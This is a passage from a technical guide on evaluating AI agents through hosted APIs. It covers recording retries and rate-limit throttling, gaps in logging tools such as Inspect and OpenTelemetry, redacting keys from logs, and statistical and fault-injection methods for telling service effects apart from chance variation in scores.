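| Parameters as sent | Shows what the harness requested, including defaults it filled in |
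| Tokens: new input, cache reads, cache writes and output | Explains quota use and cost, and reveals expired cache entries |
| Stop reason | Separates complete responses from refusals and truncated ones |
| Time in the harness's queue | Separates the harness's own delays from the provider's |
| Final result | Marks calls that failed for good |

The attempt record describes the exchange with the provider's servers. Failed attempts can have their own request identifiers, which belong here too.

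| Field for each attempt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Send time | Shows whether many calls failed together |
| Status, error type and error code | Separates throttling from a spent budget or a server fault |
| Retry-After value | Gives the minimum wait the provider asked for |
| Rate-limit headers | Show how much quota was left |
| Duration | Separates an immediate refusal from a timeout |
| Wait before the next attempt | Shows what the harness actually did |

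Rate-limit headers, where the provider sends them, are worth saving from successful responses too, because they can reveal other users of the quota. Suppose an account has a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute, and the quota refills at about 33,000 tokens per second. The headers show 1.2 million tokens left, then 400,000 two seconds later. In those two seconds, the harness used 300,000 tokens and the quota regained about 67,000, so something else on the account must have used roughly 567,000.

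### One call with two refusals

The following call takes three attempts. The times are in seconds from the first attempt.

| Attempt | Sent at | Duration | Status | Retry-After | Wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 429 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 429 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 200 | – | – |

The call takes 0.2 + 3 + 0.2 + 6 + 14.1 = 23.5 seconds of elapsed time. The two waits take 9 seconds, or 38% of the total, and the refused attempts take another 0.4 seconds. A log of only the final responses would show one ordinary, successful call.

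If that log also has the call's start and end times, a speed calculated from them can be misleading. Suppose the response has 705 output tokens and the successful attempt took 14.1 seconds, which is 50 tokens per second. Over the whole call, the rate is only 30 tokens per second, so the model would appear 40% slower than it was.

The harness got a second 429 even though it had waited one second longer than the provider's minimum, which suggests that other requests had used the quota in the meantime. Without the Retry-After value, an evaluator might suspect that the harness had retried too early.

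### Summary measures

Three measures summarise these records:

throttled share = attempts refused because of a rate limit / all attempts

waiting share = time spent waiting / clock time

failed-call share = runs with at least one call that failed for good / all runs started

The first measure excludes 429 errors that come from a spent budget. In the second, waits that overlap within a run count once.

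The throttled share depends heavily on the retry schedule. Suppose a provider refuses every call for 40 seconds, and each refusal is almost instant. A harness that always waits one second between attempts gets 40 refusals and succeeds after 40 seconds. A harness that starts with a 3-second wait and doubles it each time gets four refusals and succeeds after 45 seconds. The delays are similar, but the first harness has ten times as many throttled attempts for the same shortage.

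The waiting share is harder to distort in this way, provided it includes the harness's own queue. If the harness responds to throttling by reducing concurrency, fewer calls are refused, but more wait in the queue. It helps to report queueing and retry waits separately, because a queue can also form when the evaluator starts too many runs.

These measures are most useful when split by model and task length. In this invented example, two models each have 100 short runs and 100 long ones.

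| | Throttled attempts | Hours waiting | Runs with a failed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short tasks | 41 of 2,050 (2%) | 0.3 of 10 (3%) | 0 of 100 |
| Model A, long tasks | 5,000 of 25,000 (20%) | 62 of 200 (31%) | 7 of 100 |
| Model B, short tasks | 20 of 2,020 (1%) | 0.1 of 10 (1%) | 0 of 100 |
| Model B, long tasks | 202 of 20,200 (1%) | 3 of 150 (2%) | 1 of 100 |
| All | 5,263 of 49,270 (11%) | 65.4 of 370 (18%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |

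Model A's long tasks accounted for 95% of the refusals, although the totals suggest moderate throttling everywhere. If model A also did worse than model B on those tasks, the evaluator should check timeouts and failed calls before concluding that model A is less capable.

The evaluator can reuse the length groups used to weight the score. A run's own number of calls is unsuitable for grouping because throttling can end the run early and make a long task look short.

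Averages can also hide a few badly affected runs. If one run has 1,000 attempts, half of them throttled, and nine others have 100 attempts each, none throttled, then 26% of all attempts were throttled. The average of the ten runs' shares is only 5%. Reporting the worst run's share, here 50%, beside the total shows how unevenly the throttling was spread.

### Where retries disappear

Even a thorough harness can log only the requests it can access, so the call in the example would look different in its log depending on which software made the retries.

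| Retries made by | Harness's own call record | HTTP trace from the harness's machine |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Two refusals and a success | Three requests |
| The provider's client library | One success after 23.5 seconds | Three requests |
| A gateway or router on another machine | One success after 23.5 seconds | One request |
| A coding agent in a separate container | Nothing, unless its calls pass through the harness | Nothing, unless its calls pass through the harness |

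Client libraries are the easiest to deal with. The evaluator can turn off their retries, as recommended earlier, or record requests at the HTTP level. UK AISI's Inspect measures requests through hooks into the HTTP clients of most model packages, with the exceptions mentioned under time limits.

When calls go through a gateway, the HTTP trace misses the gateway's retries because they happen on another machine. The evaluator also needs the gateway's log, with an identifier that links each gateway request to the harness's call. A router run by another company may not provide such a log. Kapoor and colleagues found that routers such as OpenRouter could, by default, serve differently quantised copies of a model under one name. The record should therefore include the host that answered, if the router reports it.

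Coding agents such as Claude Code make their own model calls and run their own commands. Sending the model calls through a logging gateway records them, but the gateway can change how the agent works. In Accelerate Bench, for example, it prevented Claude Code from switching models after a refusal. Inspect has a bridge that passes a sandboxed agent's model calls through the harness. UK AISI notes that Inspect still can't detect when the agent runs its own commands, so the log can include every model call but miss some tool use.

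Hidden retries sometimes leave indirect signs. A call with a short input and output but a very long duration probably includes a wait, although a busy server can also make a single request slow. The provider's usage page may also show more requests than the harness counted, which means either another layer retried or someone else used the account.

A crash can erase records the harness has already made. By default, Inspect usually collects ten finished runs before writing them to the log file. It also keeps them in a temporary database, so the evaluator can recover them after a crash. Runs still in progress when the crash happens normally count as cancelled.

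### What Inspect records

Inspect logs most of the evaluation record automatically. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log includes package versions, the code commit with a flag for uncommitted changes, all task arguments including defaults, model settings, and start and end times. The log has no dedicated field for the account's quota or region, so the evaluator has to add those as metadata.

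For throttling and failures, the log's fields are useful but have gaps.

| Information | What Inspect logs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | Time, model, old limit, new limit and reason for each change | Empty when the evaluator sets a fixed limit |
| Settings changed during the evaluation | New value, author, time and reason | Someone who reads only the initial settings will miss them |
| Retries of a call | A count | No status, error or wait for each attempt |
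| Time | Clock time and working time for each run | Waits for approval or a free sandbox look the same as throttling |
| Fallbacks | Totals for each run, by requested model and fallback model | The agent's and the grader's fallbacks are combined |
| Limits | The limit that ended the run, and its token and turn usage | Doesn't show how much of a timeout was due to waiting |
| Runs that Inspect retried after an error | Each error, with the events just before it | Earlier events from the failed try are missing |

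The provider may have throttled the evaluation even if the concurrency history is empty. Any entries in the history don't show how many requests the provider refused, because one reduction could represent a single 429 error or several hundred.

For the call in the example, the fields in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* would show two retries, 14.1 seconds of working time for the successful request, and start and end times 23.5 seconds apart. An evaluator could work out that the other 9.4 seconds were spent on something else. But the fields would look the same if the server had returned two 503 errors, which would suggest an outage rather than the evaluator sending requests too quickly.

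The missing detail is in a separate HTTP trace. One command lists every HTTP request from the current or most recent evaluation, and an option limits it to failed requests. The evaluator should save this output with the log before starting another evaluation.

By default, Inspect also saves only the first few raw requests and responses for each model, along with all errors, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*. This is enough to check the parameters but not to investigate an odd response on the fortieth call, so it is worth saving every request and response for a final evaluation.

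The main drawback of logging is the storage it needs. The 50-call run from earlier sections sends 2.7 million input tokens, but only about 103,000 of them are new. At roughly four bytes per token, 500 such runs take up 5.4 GB if the log stores every input in full and about 0.2 GB if it stores each piece of text once. Inspect uses the second method. It also leaves out images by default, so an evaluator who tests computer use has to turn on image logging to keep the screenshots.

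To calculate the summary measures, an evaluator can convert the logs into tables with one row per evaluation, run, message or event, using the functions in UK AISI's *Log Dataframes*. The table of runs gives an approximate waiting share:

1 − working time / clock time

A run with 3,600 seconds of clock time and 2,700 seconds of working time has a waiting share of 25%. That figure overstates throttling if the run also waited for a sandbox, and understates it if the client library retried some calls without reporting them.

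### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard records

Kapoor and colleagues log every API call, with its token use and cost, through a tool called Weave that connects to the major model libraries. Each benchmark task has its own identifier, so they can assign calls and costs to individual tasks. Tracking costs is harder than adding up the reported totals because providers count tokens differently and often change their prices. They found serious bugs in Weave during their evaluations, so it makes sense to check the logging software in a pilot.

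Automated analysis of the full logs revealed a data leak in one of the customer-service agents that the scores alone hadn't revealed. The leak invalidated that agent's results, so Kapoor and colleagues excluded them, although they had already spent a significant amount on the runs.

A log of API calls may not record every attempt. If the logging tool wraps a library function that retries internally, it records the first attempt and its retries as a single entry. The evaluator can test for this by pointing the harness at a small local server that returns two 429 errors and then a valid response. If the log shows one call and no 429 errors, it is missing the retries.

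### What shared standards leave out

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises monitoring data, has conventions for recording model calls as spans, which are records of operations with a start and an end. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for the requested and served models, the response identifier, the main parameters, stop reasons, and input, output and cached tokens. It also requires an error type if the operation ended in an error.

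The conventions have no fields for the number of retries, the waits between them, the Retry-After value or the remaining quota. If a span covers the whole call, the example becomes one 23.5-second span with no error. If the software creates a span for each request, the example becomes three spans, but no field in the conventions identifies them as attempts at the same call. An evaluator can fix this by creating one span for the call and a child span for each attempt, with custom fields for the wait and the headers.

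The provider name field can be wrong when software reaches another company's model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, so the server address is worth recording too. The input token count should include cached tokens, even though some providers report them separately. Otherwise, for a call with 100,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones, one log might show 102,000 input tokens and another 2,000.

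The conventions are still in development, and older tools keep using an earlier version unless the user switches, so a log should state which version it follows. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the conventions now have their own repository, where later versions could add the missing fields.

Official guidance on evaluations is less detailed about individual calls. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, code commit and settings. It also recommends labelling each log by purpose, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for a final one.

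Its sections on running and debugging evaluations don't mention rate limits, retry settings or failed calls. Error handling appears only as a feature of frameworks such as Inspect. An evaluator could follow every logging recommendation and still publish a result in which throttling had caused half the timeouts. Agent evaluations are formally outside the document's scope, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. This may partly explain the omission, since throttling does less damage to single-question evaluations.

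The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, and refers readers to it for agent evaluations. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers language models and agent systems, and one of its three parts deals with analysing and reporting results.

| | Served model | Cached tokens | Retries per call | Status of each attempt | Account quota |
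|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Yes, if the provider reports it | Yes | Yes, for the harness's own | In the separate HTTP trace | Only if the evaluator adds it |
| OpenTelemetry | Recommended | Recommended | No field | No field | No field |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Model version | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

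### Removing keys and private data

Complete logs can contain secrets. API keys are sent in request headers, and an agent can print one into the transcript by listing its environment variables. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages optional and warns that they are likely to contain personal data. Leaving messages out protects privacy, but then nobody can regrade the runs or check why the agent failed.

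A better solution is to keep two copies. The evaluator stores the original with restricted access and removes sensitive material from the public one. A few precautions help:

- Never log the authorisation header, even in the private copy.
- Search transcripts and tool outputs for keys, and revoke any key that turns up.
- Replace each account name or address with the same code throughout, so that others can still tell which runs shared a quota.
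- Withhold the text of private test questions, because future models could train on it.

The attempt record doesn't need to include any message text, so the evaluator can usually publish it even when the transcripts have to stay private. It is also small, taking up about 15 MB for the 49,270 attempts in the earlier example at 300 bytes per attempt.

### Keeping runs that no longer count

Replaced, cancelled and invalidated runs belong in the archive, with the reason for each decision. Otherwise nobody can check whether the evaluator replaced runs because of faults or because of their scores.

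Amar keeps superseded runs from MANGO Arena, the supply-chain game, and has published every logged decision. An earlier draft attributed GPT-6 Luna's odd first-round result to failed calls, and only a comparison of the two stored rounds showed that this explanation was incomplete. The error would have been much harder to find if Amar had overwritten the first round.

Inspect lets an evaluator mark a run as invalid without deleting it, and records who did so, when and why. It also keeps a history of edited scores. If a grader fails, the evaluator can leave the run unscored, with a reason, and Inspect will exclude it from the averages. But if Inspect automatically retries a run after an error, it keeps only the last few events of the failed attempt. Leaving automatic retries off, as they are by default, and repeating the run in a new log preserves the whole transcript.

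### A short version for a paper

MANGO Arena now logs rate-limit waits and prints a reliability table for each model beside the results. Papers with less space can put the essentials in one paragraph. This example uses the figures for model A above, with invented settings:

> We requested example-model-2026-08-01 through its developer's API (US region, standard tier, 2 million input tokens per minute) from 3 to 5 November 2026. Every response named that model. The harness (version 2.3, commit 4f9c1e) kept 10 to 100 calls in progress. It retried throttled requests, server errors and timeouts up to 12 times, with waits that doubled from 3 to 60 seconds, plus up to 1 second of jitter. We turned off the client library's retries. We limited each attempt to 10 minutes and each run to 4 hours of working time and 8 hours of clock time. On long tasks, the provider throttled 20% of attempts, waits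 took up 31% of clock time, and 7 of 100 runs had a call that failed permanently. On short tasks, the figures were 2%, 3% and 0 of 100. We replaced runs under rules fixed in advance and published all logs, including those of replaced runs.

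## Checking whether a result repeats

A second evaluation may give a different score because of a service effect, such as throttling, delays or a silent model change, or because the agents made different choices by chance. To recognise a service effect, an evaluator has to know how much scores vary by chance alone.

### Why identical requests get different responses

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Fixing the seed can repeat the random picks, and setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable token instead. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the probabilities can still differ between runs with either setting.

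The probabilities come from long sums of rounded numbers, and the result depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of addition partly based on the batch's size. A response can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

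These differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the most probable token for 1.0% of prompts. But a long response has many near-ties, and one changed token affects everything after it. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two open-weight models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature zero under three levels of load. The load alone changed the text of 790 responses from one model and 484 from the other, but it changed the final answer on only 33 and 16 problems, respectively.

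If an agent's responses changed as often as those of the steadier model (37%), 99% of runs with ten calls would contain at least one changed response.

Caching has a similar effect, because reusing earlier results also changes the order in which numbers are added. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested 80 multi-step tool-use tasks at temperature zero, sending one request at a time. With caching turned off, repeated runs produced identical tokens in all ten configurations. With caching on, 36% to 91% of runs differed from the uncached ones, depending on the configuration. The first difference typically appeared within the first four of about ten requests.

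The researchers controlled the servers in those tests. On a hosted API, throttling can delay a call until its cache entry expires, which could change the text an agent writes even if no call fails.

### Whether load also changes the score

Text can differ without being worse. In the test by Xin and colleagues, accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for one model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the other, because the answers that became wrong were mostly offset by answers that became right.

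*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides the best evidence that quality itself varies over time. Tschisgale and Wulff gave a fixed GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no long-term drift. Regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-response averages, and the score differed by 0.14 between the best and worst times.

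The cause is uncertain. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers might save computation at busy times, for example by sending requests to quantised models, but they have no data on server load. They also found no cycle of exactly 24 hours. They propose a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce cycles of about 21 and 28 hours. The data had cycles of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, so only the shorter cycle fits well.

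*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that the hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variance in correctness for every model tested, and the day of the week less than 0.04%. These figures are for single answers, which vary much more than the averages of ten behind Tschisgale and Wulff's 20%. For single answers, that 20% would be roughly 2%, which is still far higher. Tschisgale and Wulff studied only one problem and one old model, so their result may not generalise.

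Server load clearly changes a model's output, but the evidence that it makes the output worse is weak. An evaluator who sees a lower score at a busy time should first look for timeouts and failed calls, whose effect on scores is much better documented.

### How much scores vary without a service failure

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. They tested three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, making ten passes through the 500 tasks with each combination. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

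Two of the models ran locally, and the third ran through its developer's hosted API. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points for the local models and 1.1 to 1.7 for the hosted one, so the hosted service added no obvious variation.

Setting the temperature to zero delayed the first difference between two runs but didn't make the scores steadier. For a model called DeepSWE-preview, for example, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature zero also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it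 can change the result that the evaluator is trying to repeat.

Scores on smaller benchmarks usually vary more. On the 32 tasks of Accelerate Bench, the standard deviations were 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. These estimates are rough because Liu and colleagues calculated each from only three passes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from 1.3 to 16 points, so the data don't show that Hy4-Preview is less consistent. Some of the variation comes from measurement, since rescoring the same finished programs moves a score by about 1.5 points.

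Results can vary far more when agents affect each other. Amar reran the MANGO Arena supply-chain games with the same settings and customer demand. The table shows the bullwhip ratio (how strongly each company's orders amplify changes in demand) for GPT-6 Luna in the three games with a fire. No calls failed in either round.

| Company | First round, average | Second round, average | Largest change in one game |
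|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.5 | 12.1 | 1.3 times |
| Distributor | 10.2 | 38.5 | 6 times |
| Factory | 59.5 | 99.4 | 16 times |
| Supplier | 36.2 | 85.4 | 17 times |

The seed fixed customer demand but not the agents' decisions, and each company amplified the resulting differences and passed them on. These reruns led Amar to stop blaming only failed calls.

The conclusions also changed. In the first round, the fire made almost no difference to the Factory's ratio, although failed calls had affected the games without a fire. In the second round, the fire appeared to multiply the ratio by about six. In both rounds, though, the two models Amar reran amplified demand more than a simple rule that passes each order on unchanged.

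### How large a difference is surprising

Suppose an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks. If every run had the same independent 60% chance of success, the standard error of the score would be:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

If each evaluation uses its own random selection of tasks, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.2 = 3.1 points. The two scores will then be within about 6 points of each other 95% of the time.

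If both evaluations use the same tasks, the range is narrower, because some tasks are easy both times and others are hard both times. Suppose the 500 tasks fall into three groups:

| Tasks | Chance of success | Expected number solved | Variance of the number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The expected score is still 60%, but only the middle group varies. The standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.1 tasks, or 1.4 points, close to the typical figure in the SWE-bench study. Two passes will be within 3.9 points of each other 95% of the time. If each evaluation averages three passes, two evaluations will be within 2.3 points of each other 95% of the time.

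Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation from the choice of questions. More passes reduce only prediction noise. That is enough to check whether a result repeats on the same tasks, but a claim that one model is better at programming in general must also account for data noise. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when two models answer the same questions, so repeated passes are worth running. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models on the same questions and averaging repeated answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

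An evaluator can estimate the standard deviation of a pass from only two passes by counting the tasks that changed between success and failure:

standard deviation = √(share of tasks that changed / (2 × number of tasks))

In the example, about 100 of the 500 tasks would change, which again gives √(0.2 / 1,000) = 1.4 points. This estimate uses every task, so it is much more reliable than the standard deviation of two or three total scores.

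The formula given earlier for detecting a silent model change can be adapted to whole passes. With the same error rates, the number of passes needed in each evaluation to detect a true difference d is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues give these numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

| True difference | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
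|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 passes | 36 passes | 51 passes |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes on each side, or 9,000 runs in total. Few evaluators can do that many, so most won't be able to distinguish a small service effect from chance.

### A design that separates models from service conditions

If model A runs on Monday and model B on Saturday, a difference between them could come from the models or from the days. Chen (2026) had this problem in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* when comparing versions of a customer-service test in which different documents had been translated. The agent's runs broke down 1.11 percentage points more often with only the tool descriptions translated than with all three kinds of document translated. But Chen had run the versions in different periods, and the comparison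 had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of that size, so Chen draws no conclusion about which version is better.

Running both models in the same blocks of time avoids the problem:

1. Divide the evaluation into blocks of a few hours, and give both models the same tasks in each block.
2. Alternate between the models within a block, in random order and with the same limits, so that neither always runs first.
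3. Repeat the tasks in blocks at other hours and on other days, including a weekend.
4. Choose the number of blocks before looking at any scores.
5. For each block, calculate the difference between the models on the same tasks, then average these differences.

Runs in the same block aren't fully independent, because one slow hour can affect them all, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between blocks. Suppose both models complete a full pass in each of eight blocks, and model A leads by 3, 5, 1, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 3 points. The average lead is 3.5 points and the standard error is 0.57, so the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 4.8 points.

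This design controls for service conditions that affect both models equally, but not for an outage or rate limit that affects only one. Runs from a new evaluation also can't be placed in the same blocks as runs from an old one. An evaluator trying to repeat an old result can also rerun another model from the original evaluation. If both scores fall by the same amount, a change in the tasks, the harness or the shared service is a more likely cause than a change in one model.

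### Comparing task by task

Suppose the first evaluation solved 300 of 500 tasks and the second solved 275. Treating the scores as independent gives a p-value of 0.11, so the fall could easily be chance. But if 60 tasks changed from success to failure and 35 changed the other way, McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that changed, gives:

z = (60 − 35) / √(60 + 35) = 2.6

The p-value is about 0.01, so ordinary variation is now an unlikely explanation. If 110 tasks had changed one way and 85 the other, the scores would be the same but the p-value would be 0.07.

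The test shows that something probably changed, but not what. The evaluator can then check whether the losses follow the throttling in the logs:

| Runs in the second evaluation | Tasks | Solved the first time | Solved the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits used more than 10% of the time limit | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All others | 400 | 240 | 235 |

Twenty of the 25 lost successes are in the runs with long waits. A regression can use the exact amount of waiting instead of two groups:

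score = task effect + block effect + b × waiting share

The task effect accounts for some tasks being harder than others, and the block effect accounts for differences between periods. A negative b means runs with more waiting tended to score lower than other runs of the same task.

Even so, neither the table nor the regression shows that waiting caused the failures. An agent that gets stuck makes more calls and so waits more often, which means that choosing the runs with the longest waits also selects runs that were already going badly. Busy periods can also coincide with some other fault at the provider.

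Two checks give stronger evidence about whether throttling caused the additional failures. The first is to measure throttling in other runs in progress at the same time, because this reflects the state of the service more than the behaviour of a single agent. The second is to look at how the runs ended. Throttling is a plausible cause if the additional failures are timeouts after long waits, but probably not if the agents finished with time to spare and gave wrong answers.

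### Injecting delays and errors

An experiment can show more directly whether delays and 429 errors affect results. The harness adds artificial delays or 429 errors to randomly chosen runs and leaves the rest alone. Because the choice is random, an agent that would have got stuck anyway is no more likely than any other to be in the affected group.

The artificial rate-limit errors should enter below the harness's retry code, so that the harness handles them like real ones. Their number, duration and clustering should match the throttling in the logs, because a test with one-second delays is weak evidence about an evaluation with ten-minute waits. The test's log must also mark the errors as artificial.

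In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) built a tool that injects delays, rate-limit errors, timeouts and network errors into model calls. They ran 30 tasks five times with and without a one-second delay to a single call in ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together. Runs with the delay took 48.1 seconds longer on average, and the median increase was 13.9 seconds.

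Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay spreading through the system. Ordinary variation seems at least as likely an explanation, because the agents write different text each time and some runs take longer. Every injection test should also compare two groups of runs with no injected delay, to show how large a difference arises by chance.

Small samples also make it hard to measure the effect of injected faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which injected faults into tools rather than model calls, reports success rates of 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, and concludes that rate limits do the most harm. If its 320 runs were split equally among the four conditions, the difference is 79 successes against 75 out of 80, which could easily be chance. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) paired 200 forced-timeout runs with normal runs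 of the same 40 cases. In one configuration, accuracy fell by 2.0 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 9.0 points to a rise of 4.5.

In the 500-task example, detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530 runs in each group if the groups have unrelated tasks. If every task appears equally often in both groups, about 630 runs in each are enough. An evaluator with a smaller budget can limit the runs to long tasks, where throttling is most likely to matter.

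Injection tests how the agent and harness behave when calls are late or fail. It doesn't reproduce the numerical effects of a busy server, because the provider's machines process the requests as usual.

### Replay, fresh calls and local models

An evaluator can also try to repeat the run itself. The options reproduce different things.

| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
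| Replay the whole recorded run | The recorded responses and the harness's handling of them | What the model would do on another try |
| Replay up to one step, then make fresh calls | The history before that step | Everything after it |
| Make fresh calls to the hosted model | The tasks and requested settings | The responses and the state of the service |
| Run an open-weight model normally on one's own machines | The weights and software | The exact responses, which can change with batching and caching |
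| Run it with one request at a time, a fixed seed and no reuse of earlier input | Every token, in the tests described here | How a hosted model or a busy service behaves |

In a replay, the harness returns saved responses instead of calling the model, which is useful for finding bugs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) replays some steps from the record and runs others with new code to check whether a change would have prevented an earlier failure. A full replay makes no model calls. In a test on six recorded failures with simulated model responses, full replay gave identical results 20 times.

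Replay can also correct scores. In the benchmark that Chen studied, the grader left the reference solution in the database, so a harness that graded the run afterwards checked that solution instead of the agent's work. When Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 runs on a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first.

Besides the model's responses, an exact replay needs the same starting state, code and settings, and a record of every tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run, according to *Repair or Resample* (2026). Even then, network delays don't repeat, so replay can't show whether a timeout would happen again. Matching responses also don't prove that a run repeated. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a case in which the same tool call returned matching responses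 but changed the database differently. The difference disappeared when they also fixed the tool's random numbers.

Replay stops working once the agent makes a call that isn't in the record. If the original agent opened file A and the new one asks for file B, there is no recorded result to return. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) returns an error in this case and scores an entirely new path as a failure, even if it would have worked. The benchmark uses replay despite this limitation because scores from live tools would depend on the date of the run.

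To continue a run past a change, the harness has to rebuild the environment and make fresh model calls. Substituting another model's recorded responses doesn't work. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) let a second model take over programming runs partway through, then compared the real results with a replay that inserted the second model's old responses. The replay was wrong about every change that affected success, because those responses came from a different history.

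*NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, describes fresh calls to a hosted model as a new experiment. These calls can show whether the average score repeats, but they can show whether a particular failure was bad luck only if the evaluator runs that task many times.

Running an open-weight model locally doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulation in which a connection error interrupted one run. The researchers restarted the run with the same seeds, but the new responses differed from those before the error, so they replaced the whole run instead of joining the new ending to the old beginning.

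Sending one request at a time gives exact repeats but is slow. Common serving programs have deterministic modes that allow batches, but Xin and colleagues found that these modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as usual per output token. Their own method takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, though the evaluator has to keep the same machines, software and settings. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why live services rarely use deterministic processing.

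An evaluator can also use a local model to measure the numerical effects of load, which injection tests don't cover. The evaluator can run the same tasks with the server nearly idle and then fully loaded, with time limits long enough that no run reaches them. Any difference in the average score beyond ordinary variation would then come from these numerical effects rather than from delays. The result would apply only to that model and serving software, and a hosted provider's system might behave differently.
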